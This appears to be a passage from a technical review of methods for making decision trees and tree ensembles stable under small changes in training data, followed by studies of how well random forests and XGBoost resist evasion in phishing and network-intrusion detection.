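Here |Ω| is the number of candidate splits and ε is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the perturbation budget. A small ε makes λ large, so the learner behaves almost greedily, and raising ε spreads the choice over more splits. Finding the best full tree for every split is NP-hard, so in practice Hara and Yoshida score a split as if the tree stopped right after it.

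In Hara and Yoshida's example, two splits score 90 and 89, and removing a few training records changes the scores to 85 and 86. A greedy learner picks the first split before the removal and the second after it, so the two trees always differ. Hara and Yoshida's learner gives each split a chance of nearly a half both times. If these are the only two candidates and ε is 0.3, λ is about 0.05, and the chance of picking the first split falls only from 51.3% to 48.7%.

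Independent draws before and after the removal would still give different splits half the time, so Hara and Yoshida reuse the same random numbers. The learner draws a split and a number between 0 and 1, accepts the split if its probability exceeds the number, and otherwise draws again. With the same draws, the two runs end with different splits only 2.6% of the time in this example.

The advantage shrinks when there are many candidates. Ten features with 500 thresholds each, as in one of Hara and Yoshida's experiments, give 5,000 splits and raise λ to 0.63. Suppose the other 4,998 splits each classify only 60 records correctly, so the learner almost never picks them. The chance of picking the original favourite then falls from 65% to 34%, and the two runs differ 31% of the time. Raising ε to 1 would bring the two leading splits' chances closer together, but λ would drop to 0.19 and one of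 the 4,998 poor splits would become the root 90% of the time.

Hara and Yoshida prove that the average sensitivity of their learner is at most on the order of

B × 2^B × log|Ω| / (ε × n)

for trees of depth B learned from n records. The factor 2^B appears because a changed split can replace everything below it. A level near the top has few nodes with large subtrees and a level near the bottom has many nodes with small ones, so each of the B levels contributes about the same amount. Doubling the number of records halves the bound, while allowing a sixth level in a five-level tree multiplies it by 2.4.

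The theorem also guarantees an expected score of at least (1 − ε)^B times the best possible one. With ε = 0.3 and five levels, this lower bound is only 17% of the best score, so the evidence for the method's accuracy has to come from experiments.

### What the randomised learner achieved

Hara and Yoshida trained trees of up to five levels on 436 breast cancer records, with ε set to 0.3. In each of 100 runs, they removed a random 10% of the records and relearned the tree with the same random numbers. The greedy learner returned its original tree in 10 runs, and the randomised learner did so in 72. The randomised learner's next most common tree, which appeared 12 times, differed from the original only in a small part, while the greedy learner's was very different. A team gets this benefit only if it keeps the random numbers fixed.

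Greater stability also reduced accuracy. On the breast cancer data and a diabetes dataset, sensitivity stayed almost constant until ε reached about 0.1, and then both sensitivity and accuracy on the training data began to fall. Accuracy on the test data did not always fall with them. On most of the six larger datasets, with 1,000 training records sampled from each, more stable trees were again less accurate on the training data, though Hara and Yoshida describe the loss on test data as limited.

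The exception was the cod-rna dataset, where greedy trees were both less stable and less accurate than the randomised ones. Trees there could have ten levels, and so up to 1,024 leaves for 1,000 training records. Many deep nodes would have held only a few records, and a greedy learner can easily pick a useless split there that scores best by chance. Hara and Yoshida conjecture that random choice prevents some of this overfitting. They set the depth to suit the greedy learner's accuracy and did not test whether simply using shallower trees would have solved the problem.

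### Choosing a typical tree

Another approach keeps the learning algorithm unchanged and chooses among many finished trees. Bertsimas and Digalakis, in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, imagine a hospital that learns a tree from its first patients and relearns it when more records arrive. They resample the early data many times and learn a tree from each sample, varying the depth and minimum leaf size, then do the same with the full data. For each tree learned from the full data, they calculate its average path distance from all the early-data trees and its accuracy on held-out patients.

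Their accuracy measure is the AUC, the chance that a tree gives a higher risk to a random patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Suppose the full data produce four trees:

| Tree | AUC | Average distance from earlier trees |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| Q | 0.79 | 3.0 |
| R | 0.77 | 3.5 |
| S | 0.76 | 2.5 |

Tree R is excluded because Q is better on both measures. The other three form the Pareto frontier, the set of trees that no other tree beats on one measure without losing on the other. A hospital willing to give up 2% of the best AUC would accept any tree with an AUC above 0.784 and choose Q, the closer of the two that qualify. In the experiments, the frontier had five trees on average and never more than nine, few enough for a physician to review them all.

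Bertsimas and Digalakis tested the method on six medical datasets, with 569 to 35,954 patients each. They compared the most accurate tree on each frontier with the one closest to the earlier trees. On average, choosing the closest tree reduced the distance by 38%, from 4.056 to 2.511, and the AUC by 4.6%, from 0.800 to 0.763. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, so this loss is about 12% of the most accurate tree's advantage over guessing. The closest tree also had 22% fewer nodes.

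The 38% is the difference between two trees that the method produced, so it doesn't measure the gain over ordinary CART. The closest tree had a higher average AUC than a CART tree tuned in the usual way on three of the six datasets, so the method may lose little accuracy in practice. The 4.6% may also be too high. The method allows a team to choose trees and report their accuracy using the same held-out patients, and a tree chosen for its high score on those patients will usually do slightly worse on new ones.

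The method assumes that a tree resembling many earlier trees will also resemble future ones. This is plausible as long as the data come from the same process. If a new kind of malware appears, resembling the old trees could be a disadvantage.

The representative trees in *Beyond Point Prediction* are also meant to be typical, but each is a new tree built to represent a forest. In an experiment with 100 repetitions, their predictions varied less overall than those of ordinary trees of about the same size. This advantage does not appear in every test, as the cross-validation results described earlier show.

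### Leaf size, impurity measure and choice of records

Some remedies need only a change of settings. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* looked for settings that make repeated runs agree, using 127 software-engineering datasets and a learner that chooses which records to have labelled. Its recommended configuration changes four settings:

| Setting | Default | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
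| Minimum records per leaf | 2 | 3 |
| Splitting criterion | Entropy | Gini |
| Labelled records | 20 | 50 |
| Next record to label | Best prospect under the current model | Closest to the centre of the best records so far |

With all four changes, the trees reached the 13.7% agreement reported earlier, compared with 2.9% under the defaults. Leaf size and the splitting criterion probably account for only part of this. Changing the rule for choosing records raised the share of datasets on which the learner was among the most stable from under 50% to over 80%. According to the paper, switching to Gini gave a smaller gain with no drawbacks. Larger leaves made the trees more stable but worse at finding good configurations, so the minimum leaf size was set at three as a compromise.

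According to the paper, Gini has the advantage because entropy reacts more strongly to rare classes. If one file in a leaf of 100 benign files turns out to be malware, Gini impurity rises from 0 to 4% of its maximum, while entropy rises to 8% of its maximum. One record can therefore change an entropy score more, which makes it easier for two splits to swap ranks.

Results from Dwyer and Holte suggest this explanation is incomplete. They compared entropy in C4.5 with DKM, a criterion named after Dietterich, Kearns and Mansour, whose impurity is √(2p(1 − p)). For the leaf with one malicious file, DKM rises to 20% of its maximum, so it is even more sensitive to rare classes than entropy. But on 16 benchmark datasets, DKM produced more accurate and structurally stable trees than entropy did, though its effect on semantic stability was mostly insignificant. Neither study compared Gini with DKM,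 and in both the learner chose its own training records. A team that learns from a fixed dataset should therefore test the criteria on its own data.

Dwyer and Holte also found that the choice of records to label affects how stable the tree is. Their best method learned ten trees from resampled data, asked for labels on the records where those trees disagreed most, and then learned a single C4.5 tree from everything labelled so far. They ranked five ways of choosing records by how similar the trees were across 25 runs with different starting data. This method had an average rank of 1.66, against 4.19 for choosing at random. Its trees were more stable even though they had 38% more leaves. A malware team that can label only some of its files could use the same method and still have a single tree to read.

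### One feature per level

Lower splits are fragile because each is based on few records. *Improving Stability of Decision Trees* (Last, Maimon and Minkov, 2002) addresses this with an info-fuzzy network, which uses the same feature for every split on a level. The learner adds up each feature's information gain, the decrease in entropy, across all the nodes on the level and picks the feature with the largest total. With 1,000 records, an ordinary tree may choose a feature at the sixth level from about 31 of them, while the network can use all the records that are still in nodes worth splitting.

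The network also refuses to split a node unless the gain passes a significance test. The test statistic is

G² = 2 × ln 2 × (records at the node) × (information gain in bits)

By default, a split needs a gain that a feature unrelated to the outcome would reach only 0.1% of the time. For a yes/no split between two classes, this means a G² above 10.83. In the earlier flow example, feature A has a gain of 0.278 bits on 100 flows, so G² is 38.5 and the node splits. In the insurance table, the best split, at age 39, has a gain of 0.467 bits, but with only eight drivers G² is 5.2. The network would not split and would label every driver High. That model would hardly ever change, but an insurer could not use it to distinguish between drivers.

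Last and colleagues tested the network on eight benchmark datasets. They compared it with C4.5RULES, which turns C4.5 trees into rules, with bagging, in which many trees vote, and with CMM, which learns one set of rules to imitate a group of models. A model's size is the number of conditions and conclusions in its rules.

| Method | Stability | Accuracy | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5RULES | 74.9% | 74.3% | 36 |
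| CMM | 78.0% | 76.6% | 123 |
| Bagging | 81.9% | 77.3% | 1,510 |
| Info-fuzzy network | 84.9% | 71.8% | 20 |

The network was the most stable and the least accurate overall. Compared with C4.5RULES, it lost the most accuracy on a dataset of glass fragments, where accuracy fell from 71.7% to 60.9% and stability rose from 69.3% to 78.2%. It gained the most stability on a wine dataset, where stability rose from 74.6% to 96.7% and accuracy fell from 94.7% to 90.4%. On the iris data, the network needed only petal length and was slightly more accurate than the other methods. Last and colleagues took the other methods' figures from an earlier paper, so small differences may come from different random samples. Their stability score is semantic, so it doesn't show whether the network chose the same features each time.

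Using one feature per level doesn't make the root split more stable, because an ordinary learner also uses all the records there. If features A and B are nearly tied, either could come first. But the other is likely to come next, and the two networks' trees would then divide the flows into the same four groups.

### Random splits at the top

If a split is chosen without using the labels, changing a few labels can't change it. Brophy and Lowd (2021), in *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests*, use such splits to delete training records from a forest quickly, for example when a person asks a company to remove their data. In the top few levels of each tree, the learner picks a random feature and a random threshold between that feature's smallest and largest values. It relearns one of these nodes only if deletions leave one side of the split empty. Below these levels, it chooses splits by their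 scores and stores the counts used to compute each score, so after a deletion it can check whether another split now scores higher than the current one. If so, it relearns only the part of the tree below that node.

The time this saves indicates how little of a forest changes when one record is deleted. On 14 datasets of 14,635 to 11 million records, deleting a randomly chosen record was on average 257 times as fast as relearning the forest, even without random upper splits. With this many records, the best split near the top of a tree usually leads the next best by more than one record can change. Adding random upper splits raised the speed-up to as much as 1,272 times and typically lowered test accuracy by less than one percentage point. When Brophy and Lowd deleted the most disruptive of 1,000 candidate records, the corresponding speed-ups were 52 and 263 times. Most of the relearning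 took place deep in the trees, where each record has more influence.

These figures are for forests. A single tree would probably lose more accuracy, because it has no other trees to average out a poor random split. Its root would also mislead a reader, since a randomly chosen feature is no evidence of what distinguishes malware from harmless files.

Random thresholds can be fragile too if a feature has extreme values. Suppose 10,000 flows have at most 100,000 bytes each and one has 10,000,000. A random threshold has about a 99% chance of separating that one flow from the rest, and deleting the flow would then empty one side of the split. Taking the logarithm of the byte counts first would make this less likely.

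### Starting from the old tree

A team could also keep the old tree and only adjust it. *COMNETS* (2025) does this on wireless network data with a method called TAO. TAO starts from a tree with a given structure and improves its splits, which here compare weighted sums of features with a threshold. Trained on 50%, 75% and 100% of the data, it produced the same structure each time, and the weights changed only slightly. This is largely expected, since TAO doesn't choose a new structure. The result comes from one dataset, and a split on a weighted sum is harder to read than a single-feature split such as "file entropy at most 7.2".

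Dwyer and Holte suggest a simpler rule, which they did not test. A team would add a new record to the training data only if the existing tree misclassifies it, or add every record but update the tree only after a mistake. An accurate tree would then rarely change, but the team might miss a better tree for a long time because the old one was good enough.

### Whether optimal trees are more stable

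Greedy learners can't undo a bad early split, so a learner that finds the best tree overall might be more stable. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* cites earlier research that found optimal trees more stable than greedy ones, especially with feature selection, but still unstable. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, however, found that feature selection made its greedy learner less stable, and suggests that one feature's random variation matters more when few others are left.

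There is no strong theoretical reason to expect optimal trees to be stable. The Rashomon sets described earlier contain thousands of trees with nearly the same error, so a small change in the data can change which tree is best. In the flow example, the one-split trees on A and B differ by a single correctly classified flow. Edelhertz and colleagues argue that it is hard to justify treating such a negligible difference as meaningful.

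*On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of problems, as the amount of data grows, the error of optimal trees shrinks as fast as any method can guarantee. Comparable results for greedy trees are hard to prove because each split depends on the ones before it. The theorem gives little information about structural stability, though, because two trees with the same low error can have entirely different splits.

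*Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025) tests whether optimal trees lose more accuracy than greedy ones when the features are noisy. As the noise rose from 0% to 25%, test accuracy fell by 2.39% for the paper's own optimal method, whose splits can combine several features, and by 2.93% for ConTree, which finds optimal trees with ordinary splits. Two versions of CART, a greedy method, lost 2.66% and 3.43%. These results count against the idea that optimal trees are especially vulnerable to noise, although ConTree's loss was between those of the two CART versions.

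## Averaging many trees

The methods above all end with a single tree. Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, learns many trees from varied copies of the training data and combines their answers:

1. Draw as many records as the training set contains, at random and with replacement, as for a random forest.
2. Learn a tree from this sample.
3. Repeat both steps many times, often 50 to 500.
4. Run each new record through every tree, and average the predicted probabilities or take a vote.

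Subbagging changes only the first step, drawing fewer records, typically half, without replacement. The smaller samples make the trees faster to train, and *Analyzing Bagging* (Bühlmann and Yu, 2002) finds that subbagging is about as accurate as bagging.

In the earlier flow example, one altered record replaced the tree on A with the tree on B, and the predicted probability of an attack for a flow with A = yes and B = no fell from 80% to 24%. Averaging many trees makes that drop much smaller. If A is the root split in 55% of the samples and B in the rest, the average is 0.55 × 80% + 0.45 × 24% = 54.8%. If removing a record lowers A's share to 53%, the average falls to 53.7%, a drop of about one percentage point instead of 56.

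### Gradual thresholds

Averaging has a similar effect on thresholds. A single decision tree may switch from benign to malware at an entropy of 7.2. Trees trained on different samples of the data might have thresholds of 7.15, 7.2 and 7.26, so their average score rises in smaller steps. The detector still needs a cutoff for that score, and attackers can still evade detection.

Bühlmann and Yu calculated the gain from bagging for a simple rule that outputs 1 if the average of the data is at most x and 0 otherwise. The rule is least stable when x equals the true average. It then outputs 0 or 1 with equal chances, however large the dataset, so its variance is 1/4. Bagging spreads the output evenly between 0 and 1, which reduces the variance to 1/12. With large samples, bagging also lowers the total error whenever x is within about 2.3 standard errors of the true average. Bagging gains little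 for MARS, a method that fits bent lines instead of steps, because a bent line has no jump to smooth.

Breiman argued in 1996 that the "vital element" for bagging is the instability of the learner, since averaging near-identical models changes almost nothing. On simulated waveforms, where the best possible error rate is 14%, single trees misclassified 29.1% of test records and 50 bagged trees misclassified 19.3%. Nearest-neighbour classifiers misclassified 26.1% with or without bagging. Breiman explained that, with two classes, bagging can change a nearest-neighbour prediction only if the nearest training record is missing from at least half of the bootstrap samples. Each record is missing from only about 37% of them, so this almost never happens when there are many samples.

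### Spreading out influence

A bootstrap sample omits any given record about 37% of the time, because the chance that n draws from n records all miss it is (1 − 1/n)^n. Grandvalet (2004), in *Bagging Equalizes Influence*, argues that these absences are the main reason bagging stabilises a model. A record that decides the root split whenever it is present has no influence on the 37% of trees trained without it.

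To test this, Grandvalet fitted a smooth curve to data in several ways. Counting each drawn record only once gave nearly the same curve as ordinary bagging. Giving the records that were not drawn a small weight instead of none moved the curve back towards the unbagged one. Drawing 63% of the records without replacement should therefore work almost as well as bagging.

Bagging can also make an estimate worse by spreading influence over more data points. Grandvalet estimated the centre of 20 numbers by their median, which depends on only the two middle values. Bagging the median also gives some weight to their neighbours. With clean data, this cut the variance of the estimate from 0.069 to 0.061. When 70% of the numbers came from a source with ten times the spread, only the middle values were reliable, and bagging raised the variance from 1.121 to 1.544.

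Bagging is also much less effective against groups of similar records. About 14% of bootstrap samples omit both records in a near-identical pair, but only about one in 22,000 omits all the records in a group of ten. Malware collections often contain many variants of the same program, so bagging may do little to reduce the influence of a large family.

### A guarantee for most records

Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved a limit on how much a bagged model can change. They call a learner (ε, δ)-stable if, for any training set and any test record, at most a share δ of the training records would each change the output by more than ε if removed. If the learner's outputs lie between 0 and 1, its bagged version is (ε, δ)-stable whenever

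δ × ε² ≥ 1 / (4(n − 1)) × p / (1 − p)

where n is the number of training records and p is the chance that a sample includes a given record. For subbagging with half the data, p / (1 − p) is 1. With 10,001 records, the right-hand side is 0.000025, so ε can be 0.05 and δ 0.01. At most 1% of the records would then move a file's predicted probability by more than five points if removed. This holds for any learner and any data, even if an attacker chooses the file. The outputs for one file can vary only so much between samples, and each influential record accounts for part of that variation, so few records can have a large influence.

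In a simulation with 500 records, the instability of single regression trees up to 50 levels deep far exceeded the limit, and subbagging brought it within the limit. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the guarantee to the removal of several records.

No similar guarantee is possible for the most influential record. Soloff and colleagues give the example of a learner that outputs 1 if the test record was in its training data and 0 otherwise. With half-size samples, the subbagged output for a training record is 0.5, and removing that record lowers it to 0. Someone who chooses which record to change can look for such cases.

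The formula also assumes an average over all possible samples, which nobody can compute. The guarantee is weaker for a limited number of trees. In the example with 10,001 records, about 4,800 trees would guarantee a change of at most ten points for all but 2% of the records.

### When averaging makes a stable learner less stable

Edelhertz and colleagues tested subbagging on verbal autopsies, in which relatives or carers answer questions about a dead person's symptoms and medical history. The interviews came from India, Mexico, Tanzania and the Philippines, and the models assigned each death to one of five groups of causes. The researchers trained the models on 6,115 deaths and tested them on 1,726 from Dar es Salaam. Each subbagged model averaged 500 models, each trained on half of the records.

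Some of the methods return more than one label, so the researchers used a measure that compares sets of labels. For two sets S and S′,

overlap = (number of labels in both) / (number of labels in the smaller set)

The instability of a test record is 1 minus the average overlap between the label set the original model gives it and the sets the relearned models give it. When every set has one label, this is the share of relearned models that change the label. The table shows the results after removing one training record.

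| Model | Mean, alone | Mean, subbagged | Worst record, alone | Worst record, subbagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.159 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 0.826 |
| Neural network | 0.155 | 0.011 | 0.986 | 0.908 |
| Decision tree | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.158 | 0.914 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.000 | 0.019 | 0.284 | 0.976 |

Subbagging greatly reduced the mean instability of the two unstable models and increased that of the two stable ones. The decision tree had up to ten levels and at least three records per leaf, and removing one of its thousands of training records rarely changed it. Subbagging also lowered its accuracy from 56.8% to 54.7%. For a smaller tree, with up to five levels, subbagging raised accuracy from 41.4% to 49.9% but also raised the worst record's instability from 0.004 to 0.794.

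The researchers attribute the increases to the random choice of samples. Each sample leaves out half the data, so the trees disagree with each other more than two trees learned from nearly all the data would. Averaging a limited number of trees doesn't fully remove these disagreements, so a new set of samples gives a slightly different average. For naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, subbagged models built from different samples of the same data disagreed about as much as models built before and after a record was removed.

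This noise changes the label only when the classes are nearly tied. Suppose 50.5% of all possible trees would call a file malware. About 41% of random sets of 500 trees would have a benign majority. With 2,500 trees the share falls to 31%, and getting it below 1% would take about 54,000 trees. Edelhertz and colleagues saw the same slow progress with naive Bayes, where the worst record's instability was 0.980 with 500 samples and 0.985 with 2,500.

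Reusing the samples might avoid much of this noise. If a team kept every half-size sample and deleted only the removed record, about half of the trees would not change. Edelhertz and colleagues compared models built from different samples, so their results don't show how much this would help.

Subbagging had the opposite effect on the decision tree when the data changed more. When the researchers resampled the whole training set, it cut the tree's mean instability from 0.317 to 0.125. The noise from random sampling was now small compared with the tree's own instability. This result is more relevant to a detector that its team regularly retrains on new files, while the result for one record is closer to the case of a single withdrawn file. Subbagging doesn't always work better with larger changes, though. Its effect on linear discriminant analysis, which separates classes with straight boundaries,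 became negligible as the researchers removed more records.

### Returning several labels in close cases

A stable probability can still produce an unstable label, because a move from 50.1% to 49.9% changes the label. *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024) replaces the usual rule, which picks the most probable class (the argmax), with one that can return several classes. The new rule includes every class that would lead by a clear margin after some shift of less than ε in the probabilities.

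With two classes, the rule returns both labels if their probabilities differ by less than ε/√2. For ε = 0.05, this happens when a file's malware probability is between about 48.2% and 51.8%. The output can change from "malware" alone to "benign" alone only if the probability crosses this whole band. Combined with subbagging on half of 10,001 records, the rule guarantees that, for any file, at most 2% of the training records would, if removed one at a time, produce an answer that shares no label with the original. This again assumes an average over all possible samples.

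Soloff and colleagues tested the rule on pictures of ten types of clothing, using a small neural network and 1,000 half-size samples. They removed a single record in each of 500 tests, and counted an answer as changed only if the old and new sets had no label in common.

| Method | Worst picture's instability | Correct single label | Average labels per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1.000 | 87.9% | 1.000 |
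| One network, inflated argmax | 1.000 | 87.3% | 1.015 |
| Subbagging | 0.966 | 89.3% | 1.000 |
| Subbagging, inflated argmax | 0.000 | 88.6% | 1.018 |

The inflated argmax alone did not help the least stable picture, because the network's probabilities changed too much. Combined with subbagging, it removed all the measured instability, and at most 1.8% of pictures received more than one label.

A detector that has to allow or block a file can't act on a result of "malware or benign". It could hold the file for a slower test or for an analyst, if the team can accept the delay. Blocking every file that gets both labels would only move the cutoff from 50% to about 48.2%, where small changes could flip the decision again.

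The results also depend on how instability is measured. The overlap measure doesn't count a change from "malware" to "malware or benign" as instability, even though the detector would then review the file instead of blocking it. Edelhertz and colleagues also used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared labels by the number of labels in either set, so this change scores 1/2. By that measure, adding the inflated argmax to the subbagged neural network barely changed mean instability, from 0.011 to 0.012, but reduced the worst record's instability from 0.908 to 0.493.

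### Ensembles from the Rashomon set

Subbagging gets different trees by training each one on part of the data. Edelhertz and colleagues also tried combining trees from the Rashomon set of near-optimal trees, which are all scored on the full data. They listed about 5,000 of the best trees, dropped duplicates that made identical predictions and grouped the rest by similarity. They then took a vote within each group, followed by a vote among the groups.

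Removing a record changes which of these trees are good enough to be in the set, but it doesn't change the trees themselves, so those that stay vote as before. The table gives the mean instability, with the value for the worst record in brackets.

| Data and change | Single tree | Subbagging | Rashomon ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans, 1,000 of 7,844 records removed | 0.041 (0.590) | 0.005 (0.555) | 0.005 (0.615) |
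| Artificial data, 25 of 204 records removed | 0.275 (0.960) | 0.033 (0.860) | 0.080 (0.690) |
| COMPAS, resampled | 0.091 (0.620) | 0.067 (0.570) | 0.052 (0.690) |

The Rashomon ensemble matched subbagging on the loans, and in the other two tests each method did better on one measure. Subbagging had the lower mean on the artificial data, although that data should have favoured the Rashomon ensemble because the researchers had removed the training records near the class boundary to create many competing trees. The researchers conclude that the Rashomon ensemble is promising but not a general substitute for subbagging.

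The success of averaging near-optimal trees depends on whether the trees disagree. The 5,497 trees for the loan data made only 347 distinct sets of predictions. The method involves no random sampling, so it gives the same result on the same data, but a small change to the data can still move trees in or out of the near-optimal set. The computation grows quickly with the number of features. The verbal autopsy data had too many features for the researchers to use, so the method probably can't yet handle a malware detector with 2,568.

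### Random forests, boosting and the cost

A random forest is a form of bagging, so the guarantee from Soloff and colleagues applies to its averaged probabilities or vote shares, though not to its labels. The guarantee doesn't apply to gradient boosting, where each tree depends on the ones before it. Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, credits Breiman with observing that boosting, like bagging, relies on an unstable learner to be effective.

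Edelhertz and colleagues did not test a random forest, so their results don't show whether one is more stable than their boosted model. That model had 50 rounds of boosting, each with five trees of up to two levels, one for each group of causes. Its mean instability of 0.159 may reflect its settings more than boosting itself. The model used a random 80% of the records for each tree and a random group of features for each split. Removing one record probably changed these random draws as well, even with a fixed seed.

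The number of trees an ensemble needs depends on whether the goal is accuracy or stability. In Breiman's waveform test, the error was 21.8% with ten trees, 19.4% with 25 and 19.3% with 50 or 100. In experiments with bagged trees and random forests on biomedical data, Paul, Verleysen and Dupont found that stable class predictions typically need orders of magnitude more trees than accuracy does. The features the ensemble selects as important also take far longer to settle. A team that stops adding trees when accuracy levels off may therefore have an ensemble whose labels still change between training runs.

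The main drawback of averaging is that nobody can read the result as a single tree. Breiman described what is lost as "a simple and interpretable structure". Turney's process engineers, who read trees to find the cause of low yield, would have lost the explanation they wanted.

Computing time matters less during training, because several processors can train the trees at once. Soloff and colleagues trained all the neural networks for their clothing experiment in four hours on ten processors, and trees are usually much faster to train. But the detector has to run each file through every tree. The subbagged version of the boosted model from the verbal autopsy study had 125,000 small trees, whereas the Microsoft model that caught Emotet on customers' machines had 20.

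## Evasion of security classifiers and training trees to resist it

Averaging makes a detector's labels more stable from one retraining to the next, but an attacker can still study the finished model and alter a file until the model classifies it as benign. Researchers test for this by altering records that a detector classifies correctly and counting how many it still detects. Two 2026 tests of random forests and XGBoost on security data gave nearly opposite results.

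### A test with score queries

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) used 10,000 web pages, half of them phishing, and samples from three collections of network traffic. Rajhans and Khawarev standardised the features and let each one change by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Their strongest test, Square Attack, makes random changes, checks the model's score after each one and keeps those that move the score towards the wrong answer. They allowed it 150 queries per record.

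They report the results as a robustness index, which is the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the largest:

robustness index = (1 / ε_max) × ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_max

Suppose a model is right on 98% of unaltered records, 50% at a budget of 0.1, 20% at 0.2 and 10% at 0.3. Joining these points with straight lines and averaging the accuracy over this range gives an index of 0.41. If no change could fool the model, the index would equal its ordinary accuracy. The index doesn't show where the accuracy drops. A model that is always right up to half the maximum budget and always wrong beyond it scores 0.5, and so does one that is right half the time throughout.

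| Dataset | Forest: accuracy, unaltered | Forest: index | XGBoost: accuracy, unaltered | XGBoost: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 97.7% | 0.793 | 98.1% | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network) | 96.4% | 0.184 | 97.4% | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | 99.8% | 0.482 | 99.8% | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 99.8% | 0.492 | 99.9% | 0.438 |

On UNSW-NB15, the forest's accuracy was close to zero at budgets above 0.167.

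Robustness results for trees depend heavily on the test used. Another of the tests, ZOO, estimates how steeply the score changes when one feature moves by a tiny amount. A tree's score is constant inside each box, so the estimate is usually zero and gives the search no direction. Under ZOO, XGBoost's index on the phishing pages was 0.980, almost the same as its ordinary accuracy, so this test alone would have made the model look very robust. Ten times as many search steps made no difference.

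The results also depend on what the attacker can see. When the test used only the model's label, XGBoost's index on the phishing pages was 0.653, and the forest's index on UNSW-NB15 was 0.844. Hiding the score may therefore slow an attacker, but the inputs that fool the model still exist.

The low figures in the table probably overstate the danger. Rajhans and Khawarev allowed changes that produced invalid records. In UNSW-NB15, for example, they replaced each protocol's name with a number, and the test could shift that number by a fraction. If a tree has a threshold at 2.5 dots in a web address, the test can move a page with 3 dots across it by lowering the count by 0.5. The index also counts harmless records that the test turned into false alarms, which most attackers have no reason to cause.

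Small changes can also mislead an analyst without changing the label. Security teams often explain an alert with SHAP values, which divide a model's score among its features. Even the ZOO changes that hardly affected XGBoost's labels shifted its SHAP values. It is unclear how much larger this shift is for XGBoost than for a forest, because Rajhans and Khawarev compare each model's shift with its own maximum and compute the two models' SHAP values in different units.

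### A test limited to what an attacker controls

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, used a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, a popular intrusion-detection dataset whose original version had errors in its flows and labels. Removing duplicates left 1.7 million flows with 82 features. The test could change only 42 of these features, such as the sizes and timing of the packets that the attacker's machine sends. It could not change the victim's replies, the protocol fields or the TCP flags (markers that manage a connection).

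Zaro took logarithms of the features before standardising them, so a budget limits the factor by which a feature's value can change. A budget of 0.2 lets a typical feature grow or shrink by a factor of about 1.9, and a budget of 0.5 by a factor of 5. Zaro treats the larger budget as a stress test, not a realistic attacker. Zaro set each model's cutoff to flag 1% of benign flows.

With score queries at a budget of 0.5, the forest still caught 99.8% of the altered attack flows and XGBoost caught 99.3%. These rates may be high only because the search was weak, so Zaro also ran the exact mixed-integer search of Kantchelian and colleagues on up to 200 flows from each attack family, with five random seeds. The table gives ranges because the solver left 49 flows undecided.

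| Budget | Forest: altered flows caught | XGBoost: altered flows caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.8% to 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% to 99.3% | 99.3% to 99.7% |

Tree ensembles were the easiest models to fool on the handwritten digits described earlier, but here they were much harder to fool than a small convolutional network. That network detected only 18.7% of altered flows under score queries at a budget of 0.5.

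Depending on the test, between 74% and 93% of the altered flows could not have existed because they broke a basic identity, such as bytes per second being total bytes divided by duration. Zaro repeated most of the tests, recalculating the dependent features after every step, and the trees' results changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. The exact search did not include this correction. Even a flow that satisfies the identities may not correspond to any real sequence of packets.

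### Why the two results differ

One likely reason is that attackers control only some of the features. If a tree separates attacks from benign traffic partly by how the victim's server replies, an attacker who can't change the replies can't cross the thresholds on those features. Zaro suggests this explanation but has not verified it. Retraining the models without the 40 protected features would test it directly.

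The budgets also have different meanings because the size of a "small" change depends on the scale of the features. In the earlier example of 10,001 flows with one extreme value, the standard deviation was about 102,000 bytes. A budget of 0.3 standard deviations then allows a change of about 30,600 bytes, so a flow of 1,000 bytes could grow to 31,600 or shrink to −29,600. With a factor of 1.9, it could grow only to about 1,900. For a flow of 100,000 bytes, the factor allows the larger change, because 30,600 bytes is only 31% of the flow's size. Network data contain many small flows and a few enormous ones, so a budget in raw standard deviations gives an attacker a lot of room to change small flows.

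The alert cutoff probably contributed as well. Zaro's models flagged any flow that scored higher than about 99% of benign traffic. Known attacks scored far above that cutoff, and an altered flow had to look thoroughly benign to get through. Rajhans and Khawarev measured accuracy, which depends only on which class the model rates as more likely, so an alteration could succeed by moving a record just past the halfway point.

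A model can separate attacks from benign traffic accurately and still have low robustness. The forest and XGBoost detected practically all of the unaltered attacks in CIC-IDS2017, but they were also at least 99.8% accurate on NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021, where their robustness indices fell below 0.5. High accuracy on unaltered data means that the two classes lie on different sides of the thresholds, but it doesn't measure how far from the thresholds they lie. Nobody has run both tests on the same dataset, so it isn't known how much each difference contributed.

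### Attacks from a family the model has never seen

Detectors also face attacks that nobody had recorded at training time. Zaro simulated this by removing one attack family from the training data, retraining the models and testing them on that family.

| Family left out of training | Forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (DoS) | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Distributed denial of service (DDoS) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
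| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% |
| Average | 76.2% | 40.2% |

The botnet and web attack figures are uncertain because they are based on only 221 botnet flows and 32 web attack flows in the test data. The models detected DDoS easily even without training on it, probably because it resembles the DoS attacks that remained in the training data. The same kinds of model that missed most of the scans and password guessing caught about 99% of altered attacks.

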